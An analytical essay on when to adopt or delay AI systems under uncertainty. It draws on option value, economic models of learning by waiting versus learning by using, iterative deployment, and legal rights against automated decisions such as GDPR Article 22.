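*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that the record of the past few decades refutes the extreme view that no society can ever control a technology in time. New technologies often cause familiar kinds of harm. A new factory process may emit pollutants that chemists already understand, so regulators don't have to wait for the harm to appear before they act. Engineers can also design for safety before they understand every way a system might fail, as they did by adding several layers of protection to airliners and nuclear power stations.

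*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on a book about global AI governance, observes that AI mostly speeds up and changes activities that existing jurisdictions already cover. Welfare agencies, for example, knew what a false accusation of fraud does to a family long before they used software to look for fraud. But *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists AI among the technologies that are hardest to control, because the name covers many different things and much of the harm depends on how people use them. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites research finding that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

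Early knowledge doesn't always help either. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that many experts warned about the health effects of leaded petrol at a one-day hearing in the United States in 1925, but countries began to phase it out only in the 1970s. Genus and Stirling suggest this was partly because a single scientist, Robert Kehoe, was the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, and his findings led to a safety limit that was wrong. Australia's robodebt scheme also ran for years after critics explained what was wrong with it. These cases count against the one-sentence version of the dilemma more than against Collingridge, who wrote at length about experts who protect a favoured technology from criticism.

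Nordmann objects to treating the dilemma as a problem to solve. To find the right moment to intervene, people would have to know enough about remote consequences to choose among them today, and he thinks this treats the future as something people can design. He says societies learn to deal with problems by trying something, watching what happens and adjusting. That seems right, but it works only while adjusting is still practical, which was Collingridge's concern. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, question the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power, and point out that Collingridge criticised it himself. Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies they could keep correcting.

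### A choice worth 16 or 30

Collingridge explained why it is hard to know when to act, but not how to tell whether waiting is worthwhile. Economists had already worked out a way to judge this in 1974, for decisions about wild land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a planner should develop land that nobody could restore afterwards. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, asked the same about a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their average take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk, because they leave out option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until they know more.

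Suppose a city is considering an AI system. All figures are in millions of pounds and cover everyone's gains and losses, not just the city government's. Adopting the system now brings an immediate gain of 10. Later, there is a 0.6 probability that it works well and brings 50, and a 0.4 probability that it does serious damage and loses 60. After a year the city will know which, whether or not it has adopted the system.

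If the city cannot undo the adoption, adopting now is worth, on average,

10 + 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 60 = 16.

If the city waits, it gives up the 10, but it adopts the system only if the news is good. Waiting is therefore worth

0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30.

So the city should wait. If it had compared adopting now only with never adopting, it would have gone ahead, because adopting now is worth 16 and never adopting is worth nothing.

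If the city can undo the adoption at a cost of *c* when the news is bad, it pays *c* instead of losing 60. Adopting now is then worth 40 − 0.4*c*, which is more than the 30 from waiting if *c* is below 25. Collingridge called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its control cost. If the city learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same gamble a year later without the first year's 10. Waiting is then worth only 30 − 24 = 6, so the city should adopt now.

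| Situation | Adopting now | Waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| No way back, and waiting reveals the outcome | 16 | 30 |
| Undoing costs 5, and waiting reveals the outcome | 38 | 30 |
| Undoing costs 40, and waiting reveals the outcome | 24 | 30 |
| No way back, and waiting reveals nothing | 16 | 6 |

The information is worth 24 to a city that waits, the difference between 30 and 6. Its value can't be negative, because a city that learns something useless can do what it would have done anyway. But the city gives up 10 by waiting, so being able to wait is worth 14 overall. These two measures of option value match only if a city that expected to learn nothing would have waited anyway. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argues that they are equivalent, but OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, cites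 a later proof that they are distinct.

The possible gain of 50 does not affect the choice between adopting now and waiting to learn, because a city that waits gets it too. The city is comparing the 10 it gains by adopting early with an expected loss of 0.4 × 60 = 24. So a company that promises enormous benefits from its AI gives no reason to hurry unless it also shows how much people lose by getting those benefits a year later.

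The city doesn't need to know that the chance of serious damage is exactly 0.4, only whether it is above one in six, since 60 × 1/6 = 10. OECD adds that waiting can be useful even when nobody knows the probabilities, if it helps people estimate them. But the calculation doesn't help much with harms nobody has thought of, like smog in 1908.

### When waiting pays

The city should wait only if the damage is hard to undo, waiting brings information, and delay does not cost too much.

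The relevant cost of undoing a system is the cost when the damage appears, which may be much higher than at the start. Dropping its system might cost a city 5 in the first month, but at least 40 once its experienced staff have left. Any harm done in the meantime also belongs in *c*, and organisations that withdraw AI systems seldom repair that harm.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time whether or not anyone acts. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning. The assumption fits a forest, which botanists can study while it stands. A city can learn about an AI system from other cities that use it, but if everyone waits, no one will discover the harms that appear only in use.

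Waiting can be the better choice even when the information it brings is imperfect. If the city gets a report after a year that correctly identifies a good or bad system 80% of the time, waiting is worth about 19, compared with 16 for adopting now. If the report is right less than about 74% of the time, the city does better to adopt now.

The city loses 10 by waiting. If it lost more than 24, it should adopt immediately, even if it could not reverse the decision. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the same rule for businesses, which should make an irreversible investment only when delaying it would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth.

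Economists have rarely measured how large option value is. OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn for another year before committing was worth more than 75% of what people would pay for the improvement. OECD also mentions research suggesting that Europe gained something by postponing genetically modified crops. The size of option value evidently depends on the decision, so it may not be large for AI.

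### A browser, a benefits office and a school

Mozilla has little reason to delay a browser feature such as page translation. Users can turn it off in seconds, and Mozilla would probably learn little by waiting another year. An assistant that reads people's email is harder to undo, since switching it off may not erase what the company running it has learned. The value of waiting does not determine whether either company must ask its users first.

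A benefits office has the best reason to wait. Some people lost their homes because Michigan falsely accused them of fraud, and a refund does not bring a home back. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, also give automated welfare eligibility decisions as an example of systems that are hard to change once institutions depend on them. Before deploying the software, the office can learn a good deal by running it on old claims that caseworkers have investigated and comparing the results. Delay mostly costs money that goes to fraud, though honest claimants also lose if the software would have paid them sooner.

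But the office may not count the whole loss. Suppose that 50 of the possible loss of 60 falls on claimants and only 10 on the office, while the office receives all the gains. For the office, adopting now is worth 10 + 30 − 4 = 36 and waiting is worth 30, so it adopts. For everyone together, adopting now is still worth 16 and waiting 30, so the office adopts too early even though it has calculated its own gains and losses correctly.

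Schools are a harder case because they can cancel an AI tutoring subscription at the end of the year but can't give pupils that year back. Pupils who stopped practising something they needed may be able to catch up, though nobody knows how easily. A school that waits can learn something from exam results in other schools, which researchers can measure within months. Finding out how AI affects adults who used it throughout their schooling will take many years, and a school that waits that long will have made the decision for a whole generation of pupils.

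Pupils can also permanently lose something when their school waits. If an AI tutor works, a struggling 11-year-old who goes without it this year can't get that year of help back. A school could reasonably use AI now for tasks where a mistake would show up quickly, such as vocabulary practice, and wait where pupils might lose the ability to write or reason for themselves.

### Waiting is not the neutral choice

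Postponing a new system is a decision too, though it can look like doing nothing because the old arrangement continues without one. If a hospital postpones software that would have caught tumours in time, the resulting deaths are as much a consequence of its decision as the harm from adopting bad software would have been.

Nuclear power is an example of how much harm avoiding a technology can do. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts the eventual death toll of Chernobyl at about 4,000, nearly all of them projected cancer deaths. It also cites estimates that coal-fired power stations killed about 23,600 Americans in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after tighter pollution controls. Even the 2010 figure is more than three times the expected total for Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident.

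The comparison applies only where coal was the realistic alternative, and it leaves out nuclear waste and the risk that someone diverts material for weapons. Nobody had these figures when countries were first deciding whether to build reactors. But coal's victims were easy to overlook, because their illnesses had several possible causes and no single event drew attention to them. The people an AI system would have saved are just as hard to identify, whereas somebody it falsely accuses can go to a newspaper. Public debate may therefore give too much weight to the harms of adopting AI and too little to the harms of delay. Companies selling AI push the other way, and it isn't obvious which bias is larger.

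Climate policy has the same difficulty. The OECD explains that governments that postpone action avoid spending money they can't recover, but the planet warms in the meantime, which may also be irreversible. When both choices cause permanent losses, irreversibility alone doesn't favour either, and governments have to compare the size of the losses and consider what they would learn by waiting.

Delay can also be irreversible if a rival's system becomes the standard. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, a few early adopters can decide which one everybody ends up using, so a city that waits for better software may find that its suppliers and neighbouring cities have settled on something else. If there is a chance *r* that this happens during the year and leaves the city with nothing worth adopting, waiting is worth 30(1 − *r*), and adopting now is better only if *r* is above about 47%.

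But a city that adopts late can usually buy the rival's product. Suppose that product is as likely as the first to do damage and brings 30 instead of 50 when it works. Even if the rival is certain to become the standard, waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, slightly more than the 16 from adopting now. The argument for hurrying is much stronger for companies selling AI, because a company that comes second may lose the whole market. It is also stronger for a country that fears being unable to buy the winning system or having to depend on whoever controls it.

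Fear of a rival can be self-fulfilling, since each competitor's haste gives the others a reason to hurry. Collingridge thought competition made technology harder to control. According to Genus and Stirling, his reason was that competitors come to concentrate on improving the same technology and stop exploring alternatives. If so, they may all end up with a system that none of them would have chosen with more time.

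The value of a delay depends largely on what people do with it. A town that suspends data centre construction for a year can measure its water supply, find out what happened to electricity bills in places that allowed construction, and then decide with better information. If it does none of this, it has probably lost a year's tax revenue and will face the same uncertainty as before.

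## Learning about harm by waiting and by using

Economic models of how fast to adopt AI lead to opposite recommendations largely because they make different assumptions about what can be learned during a delay. Some assume learning by waiting, in which harms come to light over time whether or not anyone adopts the technology. Others assume learning by using, in which harms come to light only after someone adopts it.

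### Waiting for bad news

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy with many sectors, such as banking or teaching. Each sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one, such as generative AI, whose output grows faster. But the new technology may turn out to have harmful uses in many sectors, which they call a disaster. If that happens, each sector already using it has some chance of being unable to return to the old one. Their example is secondary schools, which might not be able to withdraw language models even after it was clear that pupils were learning less.

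Nobody knows whether a disaster will come, but each year without one makes it less likely. If people start by putting the chance at 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, they should lower their estimate to about 8% after 20 years without one.

A sector should switch to the new technology when

extra output now > chance that the disaster comes this year × chance of being stuck × total loss if stuck.

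The total loss covers all future years, with later years counting for less. After the 20 quiet years, the disaster has about a 0.4% chance of arriving in the next year. If half of all sectors would be stuck, a sector should switch once its extra output exceeds about 0.2% of the total loss. Sectors that would do the least damage therefore go first, and the others follow as people grow more confident. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up later.

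Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an old technology that grows by 2% a year and a new one that grows by either 2.6% or 3.8%. They assume that damage would be one to five times a sector's output and that people discount the future by 4% a year. Their formula gives the following shares of sectors that should have switched if no disaster has happened.

| Year | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
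|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Society should start adopting the faster technology slightly earlier because its lead over the old one grows more quickly. From about year 22, though, society should adopt it more slowly than the other new technology.

### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

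In the model, faster growth in a technology's abilities can be a reason to adopt it later, because the damage grows along with those abilities and a stuck sector stays stuck for ever. If a sector's damage would be three times its output, it does a net harm of twice its output every year. Added up over all future years at a 4% discount rate, that harm is about 143 times the sector's present output if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and 1,000 times if it grows by 3.8%. By switching a year earlier, the sector gains only one year's extra output. Most of a fast-growing technology's value lies far in the future, so a short delay gives up little of it, while a permanent mistake does a great deal of harm.

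The result depends heavily on stuck sectors staying stuck for ever. If they could get out after ten years, the net harm would be about 19 times present output with the slower technology and 20 times with the faster one, so there would be almost no reason to adopt the faster one more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the damage outweighs the benefits in every sector, and they note that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse. They chose the 20% chance of disaster by doubling a figure from a survey of AI experts about existential risk, so the figures of 40 and 60 years illustrate the mechanism and shouldn't serve as a timetable.

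### Why firms go too fast

A firm weighs the same things as society but counts only the damage it would bear itself. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, firms bear the square root of the damage, so if a sector would do damage worth four times its output, its firms bear only twice its output. By their formula, every sector then adopts the slower-growing technology within about 31 years instead of 43, and the faster-growing one within about 40 years instead of 59.

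Sectors may also adopt AI in the wrong order. Social media companies might profit from AI-made disinformation that badly damages a democracy, and so be among the first to adopt when they should be among the last. A single tax on using AI would slow every sector but could not make those companies adopt later than the others. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest barring the sectors with the largest potential damage from using AI until a set date, and letting the others choose freely.

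*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) applies similar reasoning to data breaches. A firm may limit its use of capable AI because a breach would hurt it, but it may still use more than is good for society because outsiders bear part of the loss.

### When only use reveals the harm

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models people learning about a technology's harms by using it. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of society that adopts it, so there is no chance of finding out if nobody adopts it.

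Suppose an AI system brings benefits of 10 a year for two years, with a 35% chance that it also does damage of 30 a year. Ignoring discounting, it loses 0.5 a year on average, so a society that could learn nothing about the harm should never adopt it. But if everyone adopts it and use reveals the truth within a year, people can drop it if it is harmful. They lose 0.5 on average in the first year and have a 65% chance of gaining 10 in the second, so adopting is worth 6 overall.

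The table gives the best share to adopt in the first year under different assumptions. In the rows on learning by waiting, the truth is known for certain after a year.

| How people learn | Can they undo it? | Chance of harm 30% | Chance of harm 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| They learn nothing | Either way | 100% | 0% |
| By using | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| By using | No | 58% | 46% |
| By waiting | Yes | 100% | 0% |
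| By waiting | No | 0% | 0% |

When people learn by using and can't go back, it is best to adopt partly. At a 35% chance of harm, a society that adopts at a level of 46% has a 46% chance of discovering any harm, and it is left with less than half of the damage that full adoption would cause. An optimist who would otherwise have adopted everywhere adopts less, and a mild pessimist who would have refused tries some.

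The two models also differ in how long they run and how likely people are to get stuck, but the crucial difference is whether people learn faster when they use the technology more. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration of the slower-growing technology, no sector should switch for about 18 years, yet over those years people's estimate of the chance of disaster falls from 20% to about 9%. If harm came to light only through use, the estimate would still be 20%. Acemoglu and Lensman say they made learning independent of adoption mostly for simplicity, though they think people can recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use.

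Which assumption is right probably depends on the harm. Gans calls learning that needs no adoption "lab learning", and thinks it works where what is being tested behaves the same way outside the lab, as with drugs or building materials. He is more doubtful about it where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. Researchers can't easily discover in a laboratory whether generative AI will make pupils give up on essays once teachers can no longer tell who wrote them, or whether pupils will later make up the loss with personal tutoring.

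### Making adoption easier to reverse

In the example with a 35% chance of harm, adopting is worth 6 if people can undo it and about 1 if they can't, even when they choose the best share. This is why Gans wants governments to widen the choices they will have after a harm appears. He suggests funding forms of AI that the market neglects, so that a working alternative exists if the dominant one proves harmful. He also suggests preparing for known dangers, for example by building up cyber-security. Such preparation reduces the damage and so reduces a society's need to learn by rushing.

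*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) uses nuclear power as an example of a missing alternative. Gans recounts that early heavy water reactors were cheaper to run than light water reactors and probably safer. The light water design won because the US Navy chose it for submarines and private companies followed. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident in the 1970s, other designs had fallen far behind. Replacing leaded petrol was easier because unleaded petrol was available, though at a higher price.

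The same paper also contains an argument against spreading research money widely. Governments can sometimes do better by putting more into the leading technology until its benefits outweigh its harms. That helps only if the benefits grow faster than the harms, but Acemoglu and Lensman assume they don't. For example, a welfare office could improve its fraud software until it made far fewer mistakes per case, but if it then used the software on ten times as many people, the total harm might not fall.

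### A speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. A firm decides how far to scale up a technology, which it can never scale back, and learns both as it scales up and as time passes. Finding some harms takes both kinds of learning. Ten million pupils using an AI tutor for a month can't reveal what ten years of use does to a child, and a hundred pupils using it for ten years may be too few to reveal a rare harm.

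The firm in the model may know more than the regulator, and it may care less about harm to others or gain more from success. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator's best protection is what they call an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator uses only its own information to work out how far it would scale the technology, and forbids the firm to go further. It revises the limit as new information arrives. The firm may go as slowly as it likes.

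The cap works because the firm is more eager than society to go ahead. If the firm stops before reaching the cap, it has probably found something worrying, and society then has at least as much reason to want it to stop. Of all the rules that give the same guarantee, the cap is also the only one that the regulator never has reason to abandon halfway. It can't help when a hospital is so afraid of lawsuits that it avoids software that would save lives, because a cap can't make anyone move faster.

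Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the limits should be, who should set them or how to enforce them. They even think the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a lot. The US government has tried something similar to an adaptive limit, though. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer, because of security concerns. This slowed the release, but it would be an adaptive limit only if the first customers' findings determined how soon the next ones got access.

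A single organisation can do something similar. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI, wait, or pay a limited cost for a pilot. If the firm waits, it keeps the decision open but learns nothing about its own work. If it runs a pilot, it learns something and can still decide not to deploy. A pilot is attractive when it is large enough to reveal the harm, which a two-month trial in one office often isn't.

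### The companies' case for early release

AI companies have their own version of learning by using, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. Altman (2026) gives the company's current statement of it in *Our principles*, from April. He argues that society has to deal with each new level of AI ability, understand it and work out the way forward together, which "cannot be done in a vacuum". He promises that OpenAI will "learn quickly and course-correct".

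In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI explains that it used to expect one sudden jump to world-changing AI. In that case there would be little to learn from weaker systems, and being cautious with them would be the best way to practice for the jump. The company therefore held back its language model GPT-2 at first, out of a worry that Altman now calls misplaced. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with people learning from each one how to make the next one safe. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI says it might restrict the model to trusted users or test it in secure settings.

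Gans argues that releasing a system reveals its faults, but his argument depends on people being able to undo the release. A company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded, so the case for publishing weights early is weaker.

The other argument is that release gives society time to adapt. According to OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a gradual transition lets people and institutions experience the benefits and drawbacks of AI and put regulation in place. But early release gives them more time only if it doesn't speed up the next system. If a popular product attracts the money to build its successor sooner, or pushes a rival to hurry, people gain experience of the technology but have less time to act on what they learn.

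OpenAI's best evidence comes from its own staff's limited use of a model built for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this use revealed failures the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the safeguards and then restored limited access. This strongly supports the claim that tests alone are not enough. But it involved few users, close monitoring and a company able to stop at once, so it supports pilots much better than release to millions of people.

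### Someone has to notice and be able to stop

Learning by using helps only if someone measures the harm and someone can then act on it. Suppose the AI system that brings 10 a year now has a 40% chance of being harmful. Adopting it everywhere is worth 4 if people always notice harm and always withdraw a harmful system, and −4 if they are stuck with a harmful system. Adopting is therefore better than refusing only if the chance that people both notice the harm and stop it is above one half. A 70% chance of noticing the harm and a 70% chance of then stopping it give a combined chance of 49%, which is just too low.

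Noticing harm usually requires a comparison. The Polish study of colonoscopy could detect a possible loss of skill because doctors still examined some patients without AI. If the centres had used the software on everyone, the doctors' unaided skill could have declined without showing up in the figures. A school that gives every pupil the same AI tutor in the same term likewise has no pupils without the tutor to compare them with.

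Companies have started to measure more. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process for reporting safety issues internally, which OpenAI was introducing in September. In November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four outside research groups began to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These are useful checks on how the models behave, but they are unlikely to reveal that pupils write worse or that an agency's letters confuse claimants, because those harms appear in schools and homes and may not involve any fault in the model.

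The power to act is further behind. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes strengthening CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a deployment. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests. Under OpenAI's plan, the company that profits from a release would still decide whether to stop it, and by Acemoglu and Lensman's reasoning it would tend to stop too late.

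Agencies that buy AI can be just as slow. In Australia's robodebt scheme, people had noticed the harm but the government did not act on it, so learning about it sooner would have helped little.

### What to measure before choosing a model

A hospital, school or agency can't tell from theory which model describes its situation, but it can measure most of what decides the matter.

| Question | How to find out | Waiting looks better if |
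|---|---|---|
| Does only wide use reveal the harm? | For each known harm of similar systems, record whether a test, a pilot or full use first revealed it, and how many people were using the system | Tests or the passage of time revealed most of them |
| Would anyone notice? | Keep a comparison group, and add cases with known answers to see how many errors staff catch | Staff miss many of them |
| Can people undo it? | Switch the system off for a week at each stage of the roll-out and record the cost | The cost climbs quickly |
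| Does damage grow with ability? | Compare the damage per user from successive versions | It grows as fast as the benefits |
| Who pays for mistakes? | Add up what errors cost users and outsiders as well as the owner | Outsiders bear most of the cost |
| What does delay cost? | Measure results in places that already use the system | The gains are small |

The record of past harms will be biased because it omits harms nobody noticed. If tests revealed most of the recorded harms, that may only mean that tests reveal the harms people know how to look for. A long gap between a system's first use and the discovery of its harm is a more reliable warning, because a short pilot would have missed the harm.

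A benefits office that tests its fraud software on old claims would not learn whether caseworkers stop questioning the software once they use it every day. To find out, it needs a small live trial that it can end.

A school is worse placed, since it can't test a tutor on pupils from ten years ago. It could give the tutor to a randomly chosen half of its classes and have all the pupils write an essay by hand each term without help. Differences might appear within a year or two, early enough to change course for most of the children involved. If the effects appear only in adulthood, no school can learn about them in time for its own pupils, and the evidence will come from the pupils who used the tutor first.

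## Ways to keep refusal and removal possible

David Collingridge thought forecasts were little help to an institution that has to choose before it can learn about a harm, and that people should prefer options they could correct later. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes his definition of an easily corrected decision as one where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and where its costs are small and quick to eliminate. Collingridge also wanted technologies to be easy to control, to leave other options open and to tolerate error, so that a wrong choice costs little more than the right one would have.

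A system can have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose a benefits office can cancel a false accusation of fraud within a day, but only the supplier can change the software that produces the accusations. The system is then hard to control, even though each decision is easy to correct. Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge used control to mean society's power to steer a technology, which is more than fixing single errors. The office would have more options if it had a second supplier and some caseworkers who could take over. It would tolerate error better if it used the software only to approve claims and left every refusal to a person, because a mistake by the software would then cost money but take nobody's benefits away.

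Collingridge admitted that keeping a technology easy to correct is usually expensive. Croy objects that nobody can estimate the expense while a technology is new. If people in 1908 couldn't foresee smog, they couldn't work out what it would cost to monitor it, and the mistakes may turn out to be trivial. He concludes that a society should make some of its options easy to correct, but not necessarily all. His objection is good where nobody has thought of the harm, but weaker for a benefits office, which knows what a false accusation does to a family and can ask a supplier what it would cost to leave. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected.

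### Defaults and off switches

An opt-in default protects people who never look at their settings. If the feature turns out to be harmful, few people will be using it. But some people who would have liked the feature will never find it. The pension study showed that defaults have large effects, and Google already leaves its smart features off by default in several countries.

A single off switch helps only people who go looking for it, but it lets them turn AI features off and back on. Only about 1% of Firefox users turned off all the AI features, but the switch barely affects everyone else.

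Neither measure gives a person full control over what companies learn about her. Kane gives the example of someone who turns off location tracking in a social media app while a ride-hailing app still tracks her. Giving up her smartphone would solve that problem but could cut her off from her community, and Kane thinks both options are false choices. A benefit claimant cannot turn off the software that scores her, because it belongs to the agency.

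### The right to refuse an automated decision

The best-known legal protection for people subject to automated decisions is Article 22 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). It gives a person the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her similarly seriously, as when a bank's software refuses her a loan. An organisation may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, it must let her reach a human, give her side and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards, and stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health records.

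Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a caseworker reads the software's recommendation and makes up her own mind, it doesn't apply, even if the software influenced her heavily. The EU's highest court narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

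Courts also look at what the human reviewer does. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a case brought by four Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated after its systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The right can therefore work, at least for people who manage to bring a case. Drivers in a related case first had to use their separate GDPR right to access their own data to learn how Uber's systems affected their work.

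Article 22 is in force, but the EU is considering changes that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. If they became law, a driver could no longer show that automating a decision was unnecessary just by pointing out that a human could have made it. Turki reports that researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied this change to the Uber case and concluded that it would have strengthened the company's position. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that under the proposal Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

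Member states have partly resisted. An April compromise in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) keeps the prohibition but puts the looser test for contracts in a recital, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the law. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that governments agreed their negotiating position in October and that talks can begin once the European Parliament settles its own.

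Britain relaxed its version on 5 February 2026, a change that Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes as a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations can now automate most significant decisions if they tell people and let them comment, reach a human and contest the result. For most significant decisions, people can therefore challenge an automated result but can't insist beforehand that a human decide.

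In the United States, Colorado and California both have rules on automated decisions that take effect on 1 January 2027. Colorado's rules replace an AI law that the state passed in 2024 and repealed before anyone had to comply with it. *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (LawFuel, 2026) dates the repeal to 14 May, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls the new law narrower. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the new law still requires banks, for example, to disclose when they use AI in decisions about customers, show customers the data behind a refusal and let them correct it. California's rules will let people opt out of some automated decisions, though a business can often offer an appeal to a human instead.

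Brazil's data protection law gives people a right to have an automated decision reviewed, but it doesn't require a person to do the review. Congress wanted to require one, but President Bolsonaro vetoed the requirement in 2019. A company can therefore have software carry out the review.

These rights are of little use to people who don't know that software was used to judge them. The EU's AI Act will require organisations to tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about them. But Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* records a May 2026 deal to set new dates for this duty. Digital Watch Observatory's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that the deal moves the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

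A few places also protect people who want or need to deal with the state offline. In June 2023, 94% of voters in Geneva approved adding a right to "digital integrity" to the canton's constitution, including a right to an offline life. The wording is broad, so its effect will depend on how courts apply it. In 2022, France's highest administrative court ruled that the state could make foreigners apply online for residence permits only if it offered an alternative to those who couldn't manage the website.

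### When no trained person is left

A right to reach a human helps only if the human can do the job. Suppose 1,000 people appeal against fraud accusations made by an agency's software, and the software was wrong about 100 of them. An experienced caseworker clears 90 of the 100 people who were falsely accused, and mistakenly clears 18 of the 900 who did commit fraud. A caseworker who has hardly handled a claim in years clears only 40 of the falsely accused, and mistakenly clears 90 of those who committed fraud.

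| Who reviews the appeals | False accusations corrected | Fraud cases wrongly cleared | Mistakes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced caseworker | 90 | 18 | 28 |
| Caseworker out of practice | 40 | 90 | 150 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If its reviewers are out of practice, the agency makes fewer mistakes by telling them to agree with the software. Claimants would still have a right to human review, but the review would never change a decision. However, a false accusation is worse than a missed fraud. If the agency considers it more than two and a quarter times as bad, it should let even out-of-practice reviewers use their own judgment.

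A court can require reviewers to have information and authority, as in the Uber case, but it can't give them experience. Handling appeals alone may not provide it either, because reviewers would see disputed cases and few ordinary claims. A lasting right to human review therefore depends on institutions keeping people in practice.

### Trials, expiry dates and exit terms

A pilot gives better protection if the people running it decide beforehand what result would end it. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to breast screening with or without AI support for the radiologists. For a safety check on the first 80,000 women, the researchers set the lowest acceptable detection rate with AI at 3 cancers per 1,000 women. In 2023 they reported rates of 6.1 with AI and 5.1 without it, and the trial continued. AI also reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%.

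Amsterdam built a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation and worked to remove its bias against migrants. In a 2023 pilot on real applications, the model did no better than caseworkers and was biased in new ways. The city dropped it before relying on it, although even a pilot exposes the people in it to such risks.

An expiry date means that a system ends unless its supporters win approval for it again. France allowed the authorities to analyse video from public cameras with AI around the 2024 Paris Olympics, for example to detect abandoned luggage, but only until 31 March 2025. An evaluation committee found that the software worked much better for some tasks than for others, but Parliament still voted for an extension. In April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck down the extension because it had too little to do with the rest of the bill. The government later put another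 extension into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. The expiry date did interrupt the experiment, but mostly because of a procedural mistake.

Without a deadline, an institution that wants to leave depends on its contract. Indiana signed a ten-year agreement with IBM in 2006 for its automated welfare system and cancelled it in 2009. The two sides were still in court in 2017, when a judge ordered IBM to pay the state $78 million. A contract can specify in advance who keeps the data, what the supplier must hand over and what each side pays if the customer leaves. The EU now imposes some of these terms on cloud services, which include much AI software. Under its Data Act, suppliers can't require more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch, and from January 2027 they can't charge for switching.

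Exit terms make replacement easier, but they don't bring back staff who have left. Using several suppliers, as the Pentagon now does, doesn't bring them back either, and each extra supplier requires more security approvals and training.

### Practice without the software

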